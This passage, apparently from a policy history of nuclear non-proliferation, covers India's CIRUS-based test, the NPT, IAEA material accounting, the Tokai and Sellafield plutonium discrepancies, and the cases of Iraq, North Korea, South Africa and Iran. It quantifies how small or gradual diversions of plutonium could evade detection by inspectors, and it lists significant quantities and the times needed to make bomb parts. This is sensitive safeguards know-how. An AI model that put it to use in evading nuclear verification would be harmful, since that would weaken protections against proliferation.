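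Reactors of this kind make a little under one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat they produce. CIRUS could therefore make about 9 kilograms a year if it ran at full power 70 per cent of the time, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Operators could also make the plutonium well suited to weapons by removing the fuel early, before much of the unwanted plutonium isotopes built up.

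India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. The Canadian agreement did not provide for inspectors or define "peaceful", and the meaning of that word became the main point of dispute.

The reactor started in 1960, and India built its own plant to separate the plutonium. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material for an explosion. She replied that there was no need to discuss hypothetical situations.

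On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium under the desert at Pokharan, in Rajasthan. The Indian government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, with possible uses in mining and earth-moving. At the IAEA's board meeting in June, the Indian representative said India had broken no treaty or agreement. Canada said India had broken the reactor agreement and ended nuclear cooperation with it. Other members of the board expressed concern, but nobody suggested condemning the test.

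India's legal defence of its test had some basis. Both superpowers had tried using nuclear explosions for engineering, and the NPT promised other countries the benefits of such explosions. But a nuclear device built for engineering can also be used as a weapon, and India now knew how to make one. Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists, said in 1997 that the test had been of a bomb and was "not all that peaceful".

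Critics took the test as proof that IAEA safeguards did not work, although CIRUS had never been under them. Inspectors could have told Canada how much plutonium India had and where it was, but they could not have settled what "peaceful" meant. The NPT, which India had refused to sign, avoided that problem by prohibiting states without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose.

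### Iran and other recipients

Iran signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1957 and received a 5-megawatt research reactor, which started running in Tehran in 1967 on highly enriched uranium. The reactor was so small that it would have needed many years to produce enough plutonium for a bomb. After the 1979 revolution the United States stopped supplying fuel, and Argentina later supplied fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent. In 2010, as that fuel ran low, Iran began enriching uranium to the same level, saying that the reactor needed it. Iran was now citing a reactor the United States had given it as the reason for doing the most difficult part of making bomb material, which was one issue in its later dispute with the IAEA.

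Not all the proliferation that followed Atoms for Peace can be blamed on it. France approved its first large plutonium reactors in 1952, more than a year before Eisenhower's speech. Fischer describes American attempts in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent France from getting the bomb, and French resentment of them. Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, opposed a French bomb until the failed invasion of Egypt in 1956, then decided to press ahead with one. The invasion also led France to supply Israel with the Dimona reactor and reprocessing technology. Israel also had a small American research reactor, but its plutonium did not come from there.

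Pakistan and South Africa also received American research reactors. Pakistan's first bombs used uranium from centrifuges based on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and South Africa produced its bomb uranium in its own plant. Of these countries, only India made its first bomb with material from a reactor supplied for peaceful use. Pakistani and South African scientists had gained useful experience from the peaceful programmes, but that indirect help is harder to assess, though statistical studies have tried to measure the effect of nuclear assistance.

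### The NPT as a bargain

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union still described safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists would use to strangle the nuclear progress of poorer countries. It changed its policy in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when both superpowers had begun to worry about the bomb spreading to West Germany and other countries. By 1965 each had proposed a non-proliferation treaty.

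Countries without nuclear weapons asked for something in return. West Germany, Japan and Italy wanted a guarantee that the treaty would not damage their nuclear industries or deny them enrichment and reprocessing. Developing countries wanted help with nuclear technology. Both groups also pressed the nuclear powers to end the arms race. The treaty that opened for signature on 1 July 1968 contained some of what each had asked for:

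- States without nuclear weapons agreed not to make or acquire them, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, including anything they produced themselves.
- All parties kept the right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.
- All parties agreed to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

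The NPT went a good deal further than Atoms for Peace. A country that bought a reactor under one of the early agreements had usually accepted safeguards only on that reactor and its products. Under the NPT, a member without nuclear weapons had to declare all its nuclear material. Members also had to insist on safeguards for any nuclear material they sold to a country without nuclear weapons, even one that had not joined the treaty.

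The obligations were unequal from the start. States without nuclear weapons had to renounce them immediately and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers had no deadline for disarming and no inspectors to check their progress. To reduce this imbalance, the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to the IAEA, but the agency could afford to inspect only a few.

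The two superpowers kept enlarging their combined arsenals until the mid-1980s. The world total has since fallen from about 70,000 warheads to just over 12,000, but this decline owes more to the end of the Cold War than to the NPT, and all five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons. The expiry of New START in February 2026 strengthened the complaint about disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

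The complaint about access grew after India's test. In 1975 the main exporters began meeting in London as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1977 they agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In practice, according to Fischer, authorised exports of both stopped completely. The restraint applied to sales to NPT members as well as to countries outside the treaty. Congress went further in 1978 with a law that required the United States to renegotiate almost all its nuclear cooperation agreements and tightened control over what buyers could do with used fuel.

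At the NPT review conference in 1980, many importing countries said the new rules broke the promise of the fullest possible exchange. The suppliers could reply that the NPT did not oblige anyone to sell a particular plant, and that enrichment and reprocessing were the two technologies most useful for making a bomb. That is a sound reason for caution, but West Germany, Japan and Italy had not understood the promise this way when they asked for assurances in the 1960s.

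In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against selling to countries that had not put all their nuclear material under safeguards. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to the IAEA, but kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Several members of the treaty had given up the bomb in return for nuclear trade, and they objected that India had obtained the same trade without doing so.

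## Accounting for declared nuclear material

The IAEA checks the nuclear material that NPT members declare through something like a stocktake. Operators record what enters and leaves each plant, governments send the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors compare them with the material itself. This is fairly simple for fuel rods, which inspectors can count. It is much harder where a plant handles tonnes of plutonium as liquid or powder, because the margin of error in measuring it can be larger than the amount needed for a bomb.

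### From single reactors to whole countries

The IAEA's early safeguards covered only particular items. Its board approved rules for small reactors in 1961 and had extended them to large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories by 1968. Under these rules, a country lists the reactors, fuel and other items that it has promised to use peacefully. Inspectors check those items and any nuclear material made with them, but they have no right to enter unlisted plants. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements like this. For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that the safeguarded items in such countries had stayed in peaceful use, according to a summary by Japan's state nuclear research agency (JAEA, 2026).

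After the NPT opened for signature, a committee of IAEA members spent 1970 and early 1971 drafting a model for the "comprehensive" agreements that apply the treaty's safeguards to all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries, worried about cost and commercial secrets, obtained limits on routine inspections, which normally take place only at agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA became responsible for checking all this material, but its inspectors mostly went to sites the government had declared. The Additional Protocol of 1997 widened their access.

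The five recognised nuclear powers have voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA applied safeguards at ten selected facilities in 2024. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures. The IAEA's board tightened the protocol's standard text in 2005, but some countries kept the old text. The IAEA (2025) has since stopped drawing conclusions about those countries, because the old text limits what its inspectors can do there. JAEA counts 14 such countries for 2024.

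### From declaration to inspection

Suppose a country has just brought a comprehensive agreement into force and owns one sensitive plant, which turns plutonium powder into reactor fuel.

The government first needs an office that keeps national accounts of nuclear material and can make operators cooperate. In Japan this is the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which reported that licensees had properly accounted for all the country's nuclear material in 2025. The IAEA uses the work of such offices but has to check it independently.

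Within about a month or two, the government sends the International Atomic Energy Agency an initial list of its nuclear material, then reports changes monthly. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it excludes most ore and raw concentrate.

The government also supplies design information, which includes drawings of the plant and a description of how material moves through it. Inspectors walk through the building with the drawings and look for pipes, doors or equipment that the drawings don't show. This is easiest during construction, before concrete and radiation make parts of the plant inaccessible. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked governments to send the first design information as soon as they decide to build a plant.

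The IAEA and the government then divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The fuel plant might have one for the powder store, one for the production line and one for finished fuel. If material goes missing, the division narrows down where to look.

Operators weigh the powder and analyse samples of it. Inspectors repeat some of these measurements with their own instruments, such as detectors that count the neutrons plutonium gives off, and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna. They can attach a seal to a container after measuring it, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, they do not need to measure the contents again. They also use cameras to detect movements of material in places such as the pools where reactors store used fuel.

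About once a year the operator stops work and takes a full inventory. Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose containers at random. If a store has *N* containers, a thief must empty *d* of them to get enough for a bomb, and the inspectors accept a probability β of missing the theft, they need to check about:

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

If there are 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a thief would have to empty four to get 8 kilograms. Inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of opening at least one of the four must check 88 cans. If each can held 8 kilograms, the thief would have to empty only one, and the inspectors would have to check 180 cans for the same chance of opening it.

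A more careful thief could take 40 grams from every can, leaving each only 2 per cent short, a shortfall that a quick test might miss. Inspectors therefore make rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few. But even precise measurements have errors, and these add up across a large plant.

### How much material and how soon

The IAEA plans inspections around two numbers for each material: the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and the timeliness goal, which is how soon the agency aims to detect the removal of that amount. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the current values.

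| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to turn it into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
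| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The uranium figures are for uranium-235 alone. At 90 per cent enrichment, about 28 kilograms of uranium would contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Critics have long argued that the quantities are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reprints estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. For a 20-kiloton explosion, about the size of the one at Nagasaki, the group estimated that designers with low technical capability would need 6 kilograms of plutonium and highly capable ones 3. For highly enriched uranium, the figures were 16 and 5 kilograms. The group estimated that a one-kiloton bomb would need 1 to 3 kilograms of plutonium.

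The IAEA's figures include an allowance for material lost during manufacture, according to the definition given in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. If a country making its first bomb needed 6 kilograms of plutonium in the finished weapon and lost a quarter of its starting material, it would have to start with 8 kilograms. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms is therefore defensible for such a country, but too high for one with a skilled design team. The goals have also applied to each material balance area separately, so a government could take less than 8 kilograms from each of several areas and still have enough for a bomb.

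Lower quantities would require more inspections and better measurements, and the biggest plants already fall short of the present goals.

The timeliness goals have a similar weakness. Roberts explains in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that they are based on detecting a diversion within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. But for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the one-month goal is longer than the IAEA's own estimate of the time needed to make a bomb's parts. A government with a finished design might complete a bomb before the next monthly inspection. It would still risk discovery soon afterwards, which may deter a government that wants an arsenal but not one that wants a single bomb quickly.

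### What a material balance can detect

At the end of each accounting period, the operator works out how much material is unaccounted for in each area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the answer would be zero. In practice some plutonium goes out with the waste, some sticks to equipment, and a little decays into other elements. Operators estimate these amounts and subtract what they can.

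The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is a real example. According to figures published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo, the part of the plant that handles separated plutonium began 2007 with 737 kilograms. It separated another 1,880 kilograms during trial operations, shipped none and ended the year with 2,612 kilograms. Waste, decay and a small unexplained remainder accounted for the difference of about 5 kilograms between the expected total and the final stock.

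The remainder can also be negative. CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* reports that another Japanese plant, at Tokai, had 0.6 kilograms more plutonium than its records could explain. The surplus came from slight measurement errors. Such errors can also produce a shortfall of the same size, which could be hard to tell apart from a small theft.

The problem grows with the size of the plant. Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. For plutonium at reprocessing plants, the IAEA's planning figure for the standard error (σ) of the material balance is 1 per cent of the amount processed. If the operator calculates the balance once a year, σ would be 80 kilograms.

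If nothing is missing, the result will still differ from zero, usually by less than 80 kilograms but sometimes by more. The IAEA has to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, it must set the threshold at 1.645σ, or about 132 kilograms. A theft of exactly 132 kilograms would then have only an even chance of raising the alarm, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the theft has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold:

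1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. If somebody took 8 kilograms, the probability of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were missing. To detect that loss reliably, the operator would need a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of the year's plutonium.

Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group opposed to the civilian use of plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* treats the paper as a landmark. Official American studies had reached similar conclusions. *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing And The Problems Of Safeguarding*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the removal of enough material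 for a weapon from federal reprocessing plants could go undetected for a long time. A study in the records of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that inspectors would miss their goals for detecting slow thefts at a plant handling 1,500 kilograms of plutonium a year unless its builders added features to make inspection easier. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kilograms would need further improvements.

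### Shorter accounting periods, cameras and seals

One improvement is to balance the accounts more often. The same plant would separate about 154 kilograms in a week. If the standard error were still 1 per cent, or about 1.5 kilograms, a theft of about 5 kilograms within that week would have a 95 per cent chance of raising the alarm.

But the IAEA would now be running 52 tests a year. If each had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93 per cent. To bring that chance back to about 5 per cent, the IAEA would have to set the rate for each test at 0.1 per cent. The smallest weekly theft it could reliably detect would then be about 7.3 kilograms, still just under one significant quantity.

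The calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the plutonium still inside the plant at the end of each week. An operator cannot drain every tank and pipe weekly, so their contents have to be estimated with instruments, and the errors in those estimates can be larger than the errors in measuring the week's output.

Frequent accounting is also much less effective against a slow theft. A thief who took 8 kilograms evenly over a year would remove about 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error. Adding up the weekly results would help if the errors were random, because many would cancel out. The standard error for the year would fall to about 11 kilograms, and the IAEA could reliably detect a total theft of about 36 kilograms. But if the same faulty scale read 1 per cent high all year, the errors would not cancel, and the smallest total theft the IAEA could reliably detect would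 still be 263 kilograms.

Cameras, seals and radiation detectors at exits can help detect theft without measuring the plant's whole output, because a thief has to take the plutonium out of the building. A detector beside a door through which no plutonium should pass can respond to an amount far too small to show up in the annual accounts. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and Japan also installed instruments that follow solutions from tank to tank, and set up a shared laboratory on the site.

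Cameras and seals also have limits. A camera can record a container leaving without showing how much material is inside. If a camera loses power or a seal breaks, the cause is often innocent, but inspectors may have to remeasure everything it was protecting. It is also hard to calculate the chance that cameras and seals would detect a well-planned theft by the government that owns the building.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center therefore warned the IAEA against putting too much effort into "integrated safeguards", under which it reduces some routine inspections in a country once it has found no sign of secret nuclear work there, at the expense of accounting. The reasoning behind these reductions is sound for used fuel, because a thief would need a hidden reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, but it is less convincing for separated plutonium, which needs little further processing.

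### Missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan had two large discrepancies at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo, and resolved them in different ways.

In May 1994 Japanese officials confirmed that 70 kilograms of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had built up at the site's fuel factory. According to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for* (1994), the plutonium was dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. A spokesman for the operator said the company had "never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line".

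The plutonium was still in the factory, but inspectors could not be sure how much was there because dust inside working machinery was so hard to measure. The operator eventually cleaned out and replaced equipment, reportedly for about $100 million, and said in 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unexplained. That was close to the smallest amount the accounting could detect, but it could still exceed one significant quantity.

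The second discrepancy was at the reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than expected. Dawn's *Plutonium 'missing' at Japanese N-plant* (2003) described the difference as enough for 25 bombs.

The expected amount was estimated from how the power stations had used their fuel. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in a used fuel rod, so the first good measurement comes after the plant has dissolved the fuel. In April the government reduced the shortfall to 59 kilograms and blamed a calculation error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The revision allowed for about 106 kilograms that had gone into liquid waste, 12 kilograms left on pieces of fuel casing and 29 kilograms that had decayed into americium.

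The IAEA agreed that past measurements had been wrong. It had arranged with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste, and it expected the corrected figures to match its own data. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said the agency "remains confident in its conclusion that no nuclear material has been diverted", as quoted in the UN News article *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

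He was probably right. Fifty-nine kilograms is less than 1 per cent of what the plant had handled in 25 years, which is an ordinary error for this kind of measurement. But it is also about seven significant quantities, and unlike the dust in the glove boxes, it was never recovered. The accounts alone could not have ruled out theft, so the IAEA's confidence depended on its own measurements, years of surveillance and the absence of any other sign that Japan wanted a bomb.

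Britain had a similar case in 2005, when the Sellafield reprocessing plant could not account for nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium. The UK Atomic Energy Authority called the figure "within international standards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. That may have been true, but it offers limited reassurance because the standards allow for an error larger than the amount of plutonium needed to make a bomb.

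### The yearly conclusion

At headquarters, analysts compare each country's reports with the inspectors' results and ask the government about any discrepancies. The IAEA then publishes its findings in an annual Safeguards Statement.

For most countries with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA usually finds that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If a country also has an Additional Protocol and there is no sign of secret work, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use. In 2025, 138 countries had both agreements, and 75 of them received the broader conclusion (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026). The IAEA was still evaluating the other 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Japan first received the broader conclusion for 2003, the year of the second Tokai discrepancy, and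 has received it every year since.

In 2025, inspectors could not verify some declared nuclear material in Ukraine because of wartime conditions outside the government's control. The IAEA withheld the broader conclusion but still drew the ordinary one because it had found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

In Iran, the IAEA could not draw even the ordinary conclusion for some of the declared material. It withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear plants (IAEA, 2026). The following month, it reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). Almost a year after the attacks, inspectors still had no access to the damaged plants, and the IAEA acknowledged that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there (IAEA, 2026). It could no longer rely on its earlier measurements and seals to establish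 where the material was.

The unverified material included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Most of it was enriched to about 60 per cent, so it contained roughly ten significant quantities of uranium-235. The European Union blamed the lack of verification on Iran's failure to cooperate, while the IAEA's director general also cited the continuing military conflict. The accounting system had stopped working for some of the most dangerous material under safeguards, and the IAEA could not say whether any of it was missing.

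With a modest staff, the IAEA made nearly 3,000 inspections and other field visits in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA visited over 1,300 sites in 2024 and that its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023. Together, these figures suggest an average of about 11 days per site, though a large reprocessing plant takes far more and a small laboratory far less.

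The agency has had about 280 inspectors in recent years, slightly fewer than Acheson's consultants estimated in 1946 that a single enrichment plant would need. Its regular budget for verification was roughly 150 million euros a year in the first half of the 2020s, and governments added voluntary contributions. Member states have let that budget grow little faster than inflation, although the amount of material under safeguards rises every year.

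## Finding undeclared work and acting on a breach

Inspectors can account for all the plutonium at a declared plant and still learn nothing about a plant the government has kept secret. The IAEA learned how serious this limitation was in Iraq in 1991. It then acquired better ways of finding undeclared activity, but the governments on its board and on the Security Council still decide how to respond when it finds some.

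### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors checked the highly enriched fuel of its French and Soviet research reactors about twice a year. They entered only the few buildings where Iraq had declared material. They found everything in order, and all the fuel was still there on their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990.

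In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment and had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. Their largest project used powerful magnets to separate uranium isotopes, a method the Americans had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as too expensive. Iraq was installing the machines in a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Western intelligence agencies had mostly missed this too.

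After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country and to destroy what they found. The inspectors also had satellite photographs and information from a defector. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired over the heads of a team that was photographing lorries loaded with parts of the magnets. Iraq admitted to the project the following month, and the IAEA's board found for the first time that a country had broken its safeguards agreement.

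In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq also disclosed that it had begun a crash programme to extract the uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb. The programme began after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors had counted the material correctly in November 1990, but they could not learn from the count that the government was preparing to take it.

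Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the IAEA was responsible for undeclared material too, but its routine inspections were not designed to find any.

The access that inspectors had in Iraq after 1991 also let them show that a programme had ended. They left in 1998 and returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later, and their own investigators concluded in 2004 that the programme had ended in 1991.

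### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors checked this by sampling the reprocessing plant and its waste.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. If *R* is the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241, the age in years is about:

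*t* = 14.3 × log₂(1 + *R*)

A plutonium sample with 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 is about a year old, and one with 16 is about three years old. The Yongbyon samples were of several ages, which suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel.

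The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. To estimate the amount, inspectors wanted to examine two sites that seemed, from American satellite photographs, to hold undeclared waste. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

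### South Africa's dismantled bombs

Twelve days later, President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that his country had built six atomic bombs and dismantled them. South Africa had done this before it joined the NPT in July 1991, so it had not broken the treaty. But the IAEA now had to establish whether South Africa's declared stocks included all the bomb material.

The inspectors could not count the bombs, and South African officials had destroyed most of the design documents. The inspectors instead compared the amount of uranium-235 that had entered the enrichment plant with the amount in its products and waste. At first they could not account for all of it. They then used the operators' detailed records from the plant's years of production to reconstruct how it had run, which narrowed the gap. South Africa let them visit any site they reasonably asked to see, interview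 people who had worked on the bombs and watch the sealing of the shafts it had dug for a nuclear test.

In 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that South Africa's declared stock was incomplete or that its weapons programme was continuing. It did not reach the broader conclusion for the country as a whole until 2010. Because of measurement errors at the old enrichment plant, inspectors could not rule out that a small amount of material was missing. They could accept this uncertainty partly because the government had answered their questions and no longer wanted a bomb. North Korea's discrepancy might have been just as easy to investigate if its government had given inspectors the same help.

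### Looking beyond the declared sites

The IAEA used lessons from all three countries in a reform programme that began in 1993. Existing agreements allowed some measures, such as taking environmental samples at places its inspectors already had the right to visit. Others needed new legal authority, which the board provided in the Additional Protocol of May 1997.

In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with small pieces of cotton cloth. Laboratories can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle of uranium, which shows whether someone has enriched it and by how much. A particle cannot show how much material there was, though, and may have arrived on equipment from another country. Sampling also requires inspectors to get to the right place.

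Satellite images help inspectors choose where to go. The IAEA has bought commercial images regularly since about 2000 and uses them to follow construction and damage at sites it cannot enter. The images rarely show what people are doing inside a building, and even more rarely what they are doing underground.

Other governments' intelligence can reveal what inspectors and satellites can't see, and it was important in Iraq and North Korea. But a government may pass on only what suits it, or may have been deceived, as with the Niger documents. The IAEA therefore tries to confirm such information in other ways before relying on it. A country under suspicion may also be unable to see the original evidence against it, which makes the accusation hard to answer.

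Under the Additional Protocol, a government must describe parts of its nuclear industry that ordinary accounting omits, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. A government may protect commercial or military secrets, for example by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

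This access is much wider than before, but inspectors still cannot search a country at will the way they did in Iraq after 1991. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to adopt the protocol, partly because they object to taking on new duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

The IAEA combines all this information into an assessment of each country as a whole. Analysts work out how the country could obtain bomb material, given its industry and expertise, and look for signs that it is trying. A declared purchase of unusual equipment might mean little by itself but more if a satellite image shows a new building with no stated purpose. Russia and several other countries have objected since 2012 that such assessments leave too much room for political judgement and foreign intelligence. They do carry that risk, but if the IAEA treated every country identically, it would spend much of its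 effort on fuel stores in countries with no enrichment or reprocessing.

None of these methods can prove that a country has no secret programme. The chance of finding one depends on how large it is, how much access inspectors have and whether anyone with inside knowledge talks.

### From a question to a sanction

When the IAEA suspects undeclared work, it first asks the government for an explanation and may ask to visit. If this fails, the director general can request a special inspection, which can go beyond the places inspectors routinely visit. The IAEA has used this power very rarely. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992 to expose work done under its former dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. North Korea refused one in 1993, and the IAEA has not formally demanded one from any country since, probably because another refusal would weaken the power further.

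The director general can also take the matter to the board, where 35 governments decide by majority vote whether the country has broken its agreement. The board has wide discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. South Korea was cooperating and the amount was tiny, but Iranian officials have cited the decision as evidence of double standards.

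Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. In practice, the board can delay the report for a long time, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains. The Council then needs nine of its 15 votes, and no veto, to order anything.

| Step | North Korea | Iran, first referral | Iran, second referral |
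|---|---|---|---|
| Main dispute | Plutonium missing from the 1992 declaration | Secret uranium imports and enrichment tests | Uranium traces at undeclared sites |
| Special inspection | Requested in February 1993 and refused | Not requested | Not requested |
| Board's finding | April 1993 | September 2005 | June 2025 |
| Report to the Security Council | April 1993 | February 2006 | September 2026 |
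| First UN sanctions over the nuclear programme | October 2006, after a nuclear test | December 2006 | No new ones by late November 2026; the earlier sanctions had returned in 2025 by another route |

### How North Korea left the NPT

Any member can leave the NPT with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it does not need anyone's approval. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement normally ends when its membership does. A country can therefore build plants and train engineers as a member, and still have both after it leaves.

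The notice period was meant to give the Council time to respond. In May 1993 the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but did not impose sanctions, which China opposed. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under an agreement with the United States in October 1994, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze, but the parties postponed the inspections that could have settled the dispute over the 1992 declaration.

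The agreement broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately because it had already served all but one day of its notice. Other governments have never agreed on whether this was valid, and the chairs of NPT meetings have avoided ruling on it. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council did not respond with sanctions. In July 2006, after North Korea launched several missiles, the Council restricted missile-related trade with the country and urged it to return to the NPT. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea's first nuclear test that October.

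Removing the veto over punishment, as Baruch had wanted, might not have helped much against North Korea. China would still have worried about a war or a collapse on its border, and sanctions would have been hard to enforce without its help. The veto may have mattered more later, once the Council had imposed sanctions. In March 2024 Russia used it to end 14 years of monitoring by a UN panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

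In 2009 the Council declared that a country that leaves the NPT remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. It also encouraged suppliers to insist on a right to take back nuclear equipment if a buyer leaves the treaty. These measures might make withdrawal less attractive, but they don't prevent it.

### Iran's first referral

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building Natanz secretly was not clearly a breach, because under the rule Iran then followed, it did not normally have to send the IAEA a plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors soon learnt that Iran had not reported uranium it imported from China in 1991, or experiments that used some of it.

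Iran denied having enriched any uranium. It delayed sampling for several months at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building, but swipe samples taken there in August 2003 still contained enriched particles. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges with uranium. Some particles were highly enriched, which Iran blamed on contaminated second-hand parts from abroad. After testing similar parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that this explanation was largely correct. The samples exposed a false statement, but without the Pakistani parts for comparison, they might also have led inspectors to suspect that Iran was making highly enriched uranium.

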